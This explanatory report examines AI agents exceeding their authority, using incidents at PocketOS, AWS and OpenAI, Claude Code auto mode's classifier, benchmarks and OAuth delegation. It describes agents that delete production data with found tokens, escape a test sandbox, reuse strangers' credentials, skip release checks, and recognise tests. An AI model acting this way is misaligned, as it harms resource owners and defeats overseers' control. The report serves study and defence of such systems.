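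The agent was working on a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing software before release. According to bubbles.town's summary, the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production storage. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

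PocketOS was both the requester and the owner of the data. The executing account was the one behind the Railway token. There was no approver, since Railway carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Railway correctly found that the token was valid and permitted deletions, but nothing checked whether deleting a production volume was part of a task in staging.

Checking the requester's rights would probably not have prevented this. Some people at PocketOS were presumably entitled to delete the company's storage, and the developer who set the task may have been one of them, but the agent had not been given authority to delete it. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent wrote that it had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. PocketOS had therefore written down part of the limit, but Railway could not see those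 rules when it checked the token.

The agent also acquired privileges during the task. The rule for acting on a requester's authority assumes the deployer can know *H*, the privileges of the executing account, in advance. PocketOS could have reviewed every credential it deliberately gave the agent and still missed the token in the file. It could also have found the token and misjudged it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised the token allowed this kind of access.

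Early coverage, including in Tom's Hardware, reported that months of customer data had been lost, but PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, and that restoring the business took 30 hours. It appears to misdate the incident by a day, so these figures need some caution.

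Railway then added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news. The delay gives the owner time to reverse a mistaken deletion if someone notices it, but it does not verify that the owner wanted the deletion.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X as lifeof_jer, Crane blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. His criticism of Railway is well supported by what the token could do and where the backups were. But PocketOS itself left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read.

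Crane's best-known evidence is the agent's written "confession". When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", as quoted in robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text, which may be plausible without accurately explaining why it acted. The record of the call to Railway is much better evidence, and it is enough to show that the agent used a token made for one purpose to do something else.

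### The AWS interruption and the Kiro coding tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a service interruption in December 2025 while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Standard's summary of that report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

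The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the newspaper found that the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it.

Amazon responded publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. The company blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

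The two accounts of the incident agree that the engineer was the requester, AWS owned the affected service, and Kiro ran with permissions that were too broad, so the permission check passed. A second engineer should have been the approver. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that this review was the missing check.

The accounts disagree about how serious the event was. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration to compare with the reported 13 hours. The Financial Times also described a second incident involving an AI tool, which Gizmodo notes did not affect any customer-facing AWS service. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The report and the denial could both be accurate if the second incident occurred in an internal system, but Amazon does not address this in its statement.

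Amazon's argument about the cause is only partly convincing. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, as a person with the same role could have, but not why the deletion happened. If most engineers with that role would have made a small repair instead, Kiro's choice contributed to the interruption, and Amazon ignored this when it called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", as Gizmodo reported.

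But the press reports do not establish that Kiro overstepped either. That depends on what the engineer asked for, which is not clear from Amazon's statement or The Standard's phrase "certain changes". Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If the engineer approved a plan to delete the environment, the deletion was within the authority granted and "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had turned the prompts off and asked for a minor fix, Kiro exceeded a request made in good faith.

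Amazon's new peer review rule suggests that it no longer considers one engineer's permissions enough for a change to a production system, with or without an AI tool. The Decoder sees a tension between Amazon's explanation and its decision to add safeguards after the event, but that seems too strong, because a company might well introduce peer review in response to a human mistake.

### OpenAI's test agents and other people's accounts

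In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in supporting software, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might have the test's solutions.

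The agents also used accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a 28 July update that its models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them to access accounts on other services, including four, each on a different service, during the Hugging Face incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which did not contribute to the attack. OpenAI added that its models had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

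The requester was OpenAI, acting through its test program. The executing accounts belonged to strangers. The resource owners were those strangers and the companies whose systems the agents entered. The services accepted the exposed credentials because they were valid, but no owner had consented, since accidentally publishing a password does not give others permission to log in.

OpenAI's request was honest but risky. The company had asked its agents to attack a practice target and had removed protections to measure their full ability. It had not asked them to attack anyone else, and it could not have authorised them to, because it had no rights over those accounts. The logins therefore failed three of the four conditions: the grant, the requester's rights and the owners' policies. As at PocketOS, the agents met the fourth by finding credentials that their deployer had never given them.

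Agents had behaved this way in less hostile tasks too. OpenAI's August technical report describes a training run on 13 May in which an agent needed a missing protein database file. After several ordinary searches failed, it used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to look for the file. On 26 May, agents in another run found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face.

The July incident was much larger. On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with other agents through an improvised message board. Agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

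Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the access might not be allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called an attack using a leaked token "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. No rule had named an approver for this step, and the agent that posted "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face. Other agents with access to the same message board refused to take part at all.

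OpenAI attributes the behaviour mainly to how it had trained and tested the models. Its agents were looking for the solutions online instead of solving the tasks as intended, and training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. They also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company also points to missing safeguards. In an evaluation it created after the incident, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI made this measurement itself, already knowing what had gone wrong.

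The relay appears to have been an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal says that the customer's code had a vulnerability and that its own platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI agrees. OpenAI's technical report also describes the application as requiring no login, which does not quite fit the July description of four accounts entered with exposed credentials. At least one of the four may have been entered without a credential check.

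The count of four may also be incomplete. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more activity by the agents before and after the period they had first examined. One of the researchers, Kenneth DeGraff, found agents searching the open web for exposed keys and reusing them. OpenAI had said its July figures came from a continuing review, so the later findings add to its account more than they contradict it.

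### Comparing the failures

Checking the requester's rights would have blocked the harmful actions at Meta and Cline, because the strangers had no right to another person's account or to Cline's publishing credentials. It would also have blocked OpenAI's agents if the services could have detected that the logins came from OpenAI's test. It would probably have changed nothing at PocketOS, and perhaps nothing at AWS, since an engineer may be allowed to make destructive changes to the company's systems. The deletion at PocketOS resembles the refund that Dana is allowed to issue but did not request.

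Narrower privileges would have helped in a different set of cases. The PocketOS token only needed permission to manage domains, and Cline's agent could have sorted issues without running commands, as the researcher recommended. Amazon says the AWS role was misconfigured. But Meta's tool needed the privileges it misused, and OpenAI had tried to confine its agents to an isolated environment before they found other people's credentials.

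The companies mostly argue about which component was defective. Meta points to recovery code, Amazon to a role, Modal to its customer's application and Crane to two suppliers. Several of these explanations can be correct at once, and each identifies something worth repairing. The companies say less about who had authorised the action, which is why a company can truthfully report that a tool worked as designed even when it acted for the wrong person.

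Five incidents that became public cannot show how often agents overstep, a question that researchers have studied in controlled tests.

| | Meta | Cline | PocketOS | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of failure** | System served outsiders | Agent probably served an outsider | Agent exceeded an honest request | Agent may have exceeded an honest request | Agents exceeded an honest but risky request |
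| **Requester** | Strangers using the support tool | Author of a public issue | PocketOS | An AWS engineer | OpenAI, through its test program |
| **Executing account** | Meta's account recovery system | GitHub workflow, then a publishing token | Account behind a Railway token made for managing domains | Role with overly broad permissions | Accounts belonging to strangers |
| **Resource owner** | Instagram users | Cline, and programmers who installed its package | PocketOS | AWS | Account holders, Hugging Face and other companies |
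| **Approver** | None | Maintainers, in the normal production release process only | None | A second engineer, whose approval AWS did not require | None, though one agent accepted another's "GO" |
| **Check that passed** | The tool could request reset links | Any user could start the workflow, and the token was valid | The token permitted deletions | The role permitted the change | The exposed credentials were valid |
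| **Missing check** | Whether the email address matched the account | Whether the issue's author could have commands run | Whether the deletion was part of the task | Whether a second person approved | Whether the owners consented |
| **Damage** | Up to 20,225 people affected | Unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads | Live database and backups deleted, later recovered | One service interrupted in one region | Hugging Face compromised, and four accounts used elsewhere |
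| **Main dispute** | Chatbot or separate recovery code | Whether the unrequested program was harmless | Share of blame among Cursor, Railway and PocketOS | AI tool or user error | Extent of the activity |

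## How well do AI agents keep to what the requester granted?

To measure how often agents overstep, someone has to decide whether the request covered each action. This is hard because people make brief requests. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" wants it to delete some *branches*, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The request does not specify how old a branch has to be or whether colleagues' branches count. It also leaves open whether the agent should delete only the copies on the programmer's computer or also the *remote* branches, which are on the team's shared server.

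Most people would say the request covers an abandoned experiment on the programmer's laptop but not a branch a colleague is working on today. They would disagree about many branches in between. An agent that reaches one of these can ask, choose the narrowest reading of the request, or guess.

The narrowest reading of a request is not always right. *the tests passed the patch still guessed*, a LessWrong post about a benchmark for coding agents, discusses a policy that belongs to every queue in a system, so an agent that fixes only one queue has done too little. The post's author had assumed that smaller changes were safer, but dropped that assumption after reviewing 18 earlier attempts. Software tests cannot determine the right scope either, because they cannot supply a decision about ownership that nobody wrote down.

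### Patterns in Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from it, some in adapted form. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer.

One agent, asked to clean up old branches, listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. Another was told to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. It tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have been someone else's. A third agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. A fourth tried to release software and, when a preliminary check failed, ran the command again with an option that skips the check.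 A fifth, trying to share a script for debugging, prepared to post it on an external site.

These agents broke different parts of the rule for acting on a requester's authority. Deleting remote branches may be within the programmer's rights but outside the grant, like the refund that Dana could issue but did not request. Cancelling a colleague's job could also violate the owner's policy. An agent that looks for other tokens is trying to expand *H*, the privileges it can use, as the agent at PocketOS did. Skipping the failed check bypasses a condition that someone set for every release, whoever requests it.

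Anthropic calls an agent *overeager* when it understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic distinguishes this from an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing, though both can happen without an attacker. Better information about the resource could prevent the mistake, but an overeager agent may know what the resource is and delete it because it is in the way.

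### How auto mode judges authorisation

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. In *auto mode*, a second language model, the *classifier*, decides instead of the user. Claude Code always allows reading and searching without consulting the classifier. It also allows edits to files inside the project directory this way, because programmers can review those through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

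The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could include arguments for the action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic also removes tool results because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks full *provenance*, a record of which party or source each value or instruction came from. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

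Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Dana's two refunds illustrate why. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach.

The classifier works in two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err towards blocking.
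2. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

Both stages treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. More than twenty rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletions, searches for usable credentials, and changes to shared jobs that the agent did not create. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user.

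Auto mode therefore tries to infer the grant, *G*, from a conversation. The classifier has no list of what the requester is personally entitled to do, and it has no information about an owner's policy beyond what someone has written into the rules.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and counted every block as a mistake. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%, or about 40.

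The company also collected 52 real overreaching actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first filter alone missed 6.6%, so the second stage accounts for many of the misses. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) In a separate test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

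The sample of 52 contains only overreach that somebody noticed. If a classifier tends to miss the same subtle actions people miss, the true rate is higher than 17%.

The miss rate is a share of overreaching actions, not of all actions. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 calls overstep. The classifier would block 83 of them and miss 17. It would also block about 400 harmless calls. Blocking a harmless call is an inconvenience, since the agent usually finds another way, but any of the 17 missed calls could delete a database.

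In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It found something in the conversation that looked like approval and did not check whether the approval covered this action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code). That does not authorise a *force-push*, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, but that approval did not extend to the new one, just as Dana's consent to one refund would not cover the next. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

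*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, recorded auto mode's decisions on particular calls that the testers instructed Claude Code to propose. They put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a deployer gives a model. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is reasonable if the requester wrote the message. But at Cline, the text of a public post went directly into the agent's instructions, and in a set-up like that auto mode's classifier could mistake a stranger's words for the requester's consent.

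According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user consents. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Their wording ranged from an exact command to remarks such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many targets they could match and whether they concerned test or production systems.

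For every request, the researchers used the ticket number, owner and environment it gave to list which targets the agent was allowed to change and which it had to leave alone. A colleague's job might have almost the same name as the user's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in Claude Code with auto mode on, in isolated copies of a simulated system. There was no attacker, and the safeguard was the one that real users had at the time.

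The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request.

| Actions | Overreaching actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The edits went unchecked because of the rule that allows changes inside the project directory. In the simulation, that directory held the files recording which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record directly, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the most natural tool available and was not trying to evade the check. The gap matters more where files control live systems than in a project that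 contains only source code, where an edit changes nothing until someone runs it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval methods, still describes file operations inside the working directory as skipping the classifier.

The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Anthropic started with actions that people had recognised as overreach during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues counted any change to a target outside their permitted list, deliberately placed forbidden targets beside permitted ones, and included actions that the classifier never saw. The 70.3% figure excludes those unseen actions, but the other differences remain. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic.

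The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, but lowest, at 72.7%, for one of the levels in between, so vague wording does not explain the result. The number of targets seemed to matter more. Auto mode missed 94.4% of overreaching actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when it used the broadest description, though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to commands that look sweeping and does not check whether a particular target is authorised. Often it could not check, because a job's owner may appear only in the tool results that Anthropic removes.

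Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. The study was limited because it used one model, ran each request once, and relied on another Claude model to judge the actions. That judge agreed with a human on 44 of 50 actions. But the agent made mistakes that office workers would recognise, such as cancelling the wrong person's job.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the context it lacked in April. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% applies only to deliberate attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the rate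 in real use. The classifier now also receives information on whether there is unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

These errors now affect more people. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Such evidence from deployed agents is rare. However, users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and a model graded the sessions. The figures also don't measure how common such actions are in unflagged sessions.

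### Overreach when nothing blocks it

Researchers measure how often an agent tries to exceed what the requester granted by turning the safeguards off and watching what it does, because a classifier's error rate does not measure this.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks with the permission checks disabled. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. A conventional test would have counted this as a success because the rubbish was gone.

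Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source alternative that stops to ask before continuing. The model was the same, so the difference came from the runtime around it. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks across three models, against 69.9% for Claude Code, so its lower rate did not come from finishing less work, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The overstepping rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic rules had flagged turned out to be acceptable, all of them in one type of task.

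Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits helps, by giving agents 76 tasks with and without a paragraph setting out what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and from zero to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. In the larger and more varied set of tasks, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Dana could therefore reduce the risk of an unwanted refund by adding "don't change anything", but probably by less than in the 76-task test.

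Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding an instruction and developed them into 286 tasks, from office work to healthcare. Each task specifies what counts as finished and which actions are forbidden, and an agent can finish it without taking any of those actions. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

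Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was almost the same, 19.1%, in the tasks that agents completed. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the overall rate, which went from 19.3% to 19.1%.

The agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would cause direct harm (17.9% and 20.8% in matched pairs of tasks). More than a third of all oversteps occurred in tasks where the forbidden action would cause no direct harm. A safety test that counts only damage would miss these, but a user might well object if an agent archived her email when she had asked only for suggestions.

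In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often when the pressure was innocent (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). The pressure could come from a message, an old record or something that happened during the task. This may be because developers have trained models to distrust planted commands but not to doubt their own ideas about how to help.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, runtime, reasoning effort and type of work. But agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice, so the association does not prove that asking prevents overreach. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, which a busy person might not do.

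In *SNARE* (2026), which covers 10,000 runs of coding agents, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 25,207 runs of 13 models and no attacker, found almost the same rate. *SNARE* generated tasks to bring out overeager behaviour, while *Authorization Drift* built its tasks from known failures and excluded those in which agents complied too easily. Selecting tasks this way is sensible for comparing models, but it raises the rate above what ordinary tasks would produce, so these results don't show that agents exceed one request in five in daily use. *Authorization Drift* also counted only forbidden actions listed in advance, so its agents may have overstepped in other ways.

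### Unneeded privileges and found credentials

Some agents stay close to the requested task but use broader permissions than it needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the action. If it had gone through, the person would have received the access they wanted, plus many permissions nobody meant to grant.

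*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a way to isolate this tendency. An agent receives a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and human reviewers confirm beforehand that every tool is sufficient for the task, so an agent that picks a high-privilege tool did not need it. At Dana's company, the equivalent would be using a tool that can edit invoices just to read one.

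Several of the tests involve credentials. In one SNARE task, a user asks the agent only to move an old database to a new format. The researchers show results for four combinations of agent and model, and all four exposed the production credentials, though the agents could have referred to them indirectly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. The agent listed the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. It also searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing the task.

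The highest rates come from tests in which someone attacks the agent. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that attacks on agents with access to real services succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided one step at a time, and 79.05% of the time when it planned first. These figures show how easily an attacker can misuse an agent's privileges, but they provide little evidence of how agents behave when nobody provokes them.

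The table sets out the conditions behind the main figures.

| Source | Conditions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Real work by its employees | Ordinary calls that the classifier blocked | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Real work by its employees | Overreaching actions that the classifier missed | 17% |
| Anthropic | Deployed, with auto mode on | Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 2.4% |
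| Ji and colleagues | Simulated work, auto mode on, ambiguous requests | Overreaching actions that auto mode allowed | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo | Provoked by artificial attacks, classifier on | Attacks that the classifier missed | 7% |
| Qu and colleagues | Harmless tasks, permission checks off | Runs in which Sonnet 4.6 overstepped | 1.1% to 27.7% |
| *SNARE* | Harmless tasks designed to bring out overreach | Tasks that led to overreach | 19.51% |
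| Zhang and colleagues | Forbidden actions left possible, some runs with attacks | Runs in which an agent overstepped | 19.2% |
| *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* | Provoked by attacks | Attacks that succeeded | 79.05% to 90.55% |

A deployer needs to know both how often an agent tries to overstep and what share of those attempts a safeguard misses. Suppose an agent attempts one overreaching action in 20 of every 100 tasks. A classifier that misses 17% of those actions would let three or four through, and one that misses 81% would let through about 16. Nobody has measured both rates on the same ordinary work, so this calculation illustrates the range and does not predict what a company will see.

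### What Anthropic reports about newer models

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic traces its public record of overeager agents to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model used in the PocketOS deletion. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes similar findings from pre-release testing, in which the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission.

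The same card describes how the model acted under a very broad grant. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had it run a simulated vending machine business and told it to "do what it takes to maximize profits". The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then considered not sending it. It also tried to fix prices with competitors. Anthropic was unsure how much the wording contributed to this behavior, but advised developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

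Later models appear to do better. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a third-party page that summarises Anthropic's findings, reports that destructive actions on production systems fell from 8.2% for Opus 4.6 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it is given. Anthropic bases this on thousands of simulated scenarios, some resembling real incidents, and acknowledges that the model still has limits.

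An agent can keep to what its requester granted and still do harm if the request itself is malicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

Anthropic's overall risk assessment has not improved along with these results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the next version. The rating covers only catastrophic harm, so a model rated "low" could still often exceed its permissions in small ways.

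Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute examined an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no case in which it sabotaged safety research. But when asked to tell a simulated conversation from a real one, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The institute warned that this ability could make the model's behaviour in the tests a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The same concern applies to simulated tests of overreach, where a model that suspects it is being tested might ask before deleting a file that it would otherwise have deleted without asking.

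## How can a request carry the requester's authority to the resource?

Agents overstep often enough that a company cannot rely on the model alone to stay within what Dana asked for. The accounting system must be able to refuse a call, which requires more information than which account is calling. The usual solution is for the agent to present a token that names the person it is working for. Such tokens commonly follow OAuth, the standard from the earlier photo-printing example. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that OAuth is nearly two decades old, so its designers did not have AI agents in mind.

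### What an access token asserts

OAuth has four parties. The *resource owner* allows access, the *client* is the application that requests it, the *authorisation server* issues tokens, and the *resource server* holds the data and accepts the tokens. At Dana's company, the agent's runtime is the client, the company's sign-in system is the authorisation server, and the accounting system is the resource server. Dana is the resource owner in OAuth's terms because she signs in and consents, but the finance department owns the ledger. Either the authorisation server or the accounting system therefore has to apply Finance's rules separately.

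An *access token* records the authorisation server's decision to let a client do certain things. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short lists of labelled statements called *claims*. The authorisation server signs the list so that any change can be detected. The claims typically give the token's issuer, the person it is about, the service it is for, its expiry time and its scope.

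A *bearer token* works for anyone who holds it. Some systems tie the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. This protects Dana against theft, but not against an agent that misuses its own token.

### Service account, impersonation or delegation

In the simplest arrangement, the agent presents its own service credential and nothing else. The accounting system can then check the request only against the account's eight privileges, and its log records only the account.

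The agent can instead *impersonate* Dana. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for trading one token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain that an impersonator receives the other party's rights within a defined context and is indistinguishable from that party there. The accounting system would treat the agent's calls as Dana's own and refuse the five operations she has no right to perform. It would still accept the refund she never requested, and it could not enforce any limit meant for the agent. For example, if the deployer had decided that agents must never issue refunds, the system could not apply that rule to a call that appeared to come from Dana.

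An impersonation token can at least have a narrow scope, a short life or a limit of one use. Consumer agents sometimes impersonate people more crudely, by signing in with the customer's password and one-time code. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains that the session then looks to the shop like an ordinary human login, and the logs point to the customer if an order goes wrong. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, over this kind of access in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. Even if that is true, Amazon still could not tell the agent from the customer.

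In *delegation*, the token names both Dana and the agent. The accounting system can look up the rights of each and refuse a call unless both are allowed to make it. It can also block one faulty agent without locking Dana out, or set a lower limit for refunds made through agents.

| | Service account alone | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the accounting system can identify** | The agent's account | Dana | Dana and the agent |
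| **Whose rights it can check** | The account's | Dana's | Both |
| **Agent reads payroll** | Allowed | Refused | Refused, if the system checks Dana's rights |
| **Agent issues an unrequested refund** | Allowed | Allowed, unless the token's scope excludes it | Allowed, unless the token's scope excludes it |
| **Agent exceeds a limit that applies only to agents** | Refused | Allowed | Refused, if the system checks the agent's rights |
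| **Name in the log** | The agent's account | Dana | Both |

### How the agent obtains a token that names Dana

An agent cannot write a delegated token itself, because the token needs the authorisation server's signature. It has to trade for one. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the exchange for Dana's request could go like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token about her, which becomes the *subject token*. It can include a "may_act" claim naming a party that is allowed to act for her, in this case the invoice agent.
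2. The agent sends the subject token to the authorisation server, along with an *actor token* that represents its own identity. It also names the service it wants to call, known as the *audience*, and the scope it wants.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens. It can use the "may_act" claim to decide whether this agent may act for Dana, and it applies the company's policy.
4. If everything passes, the server issues a new token with Dana as its subject and the agent in an "act" claim. If the new token's scope differs from the one the agent requested, the server has to include the actual scope in its reply.
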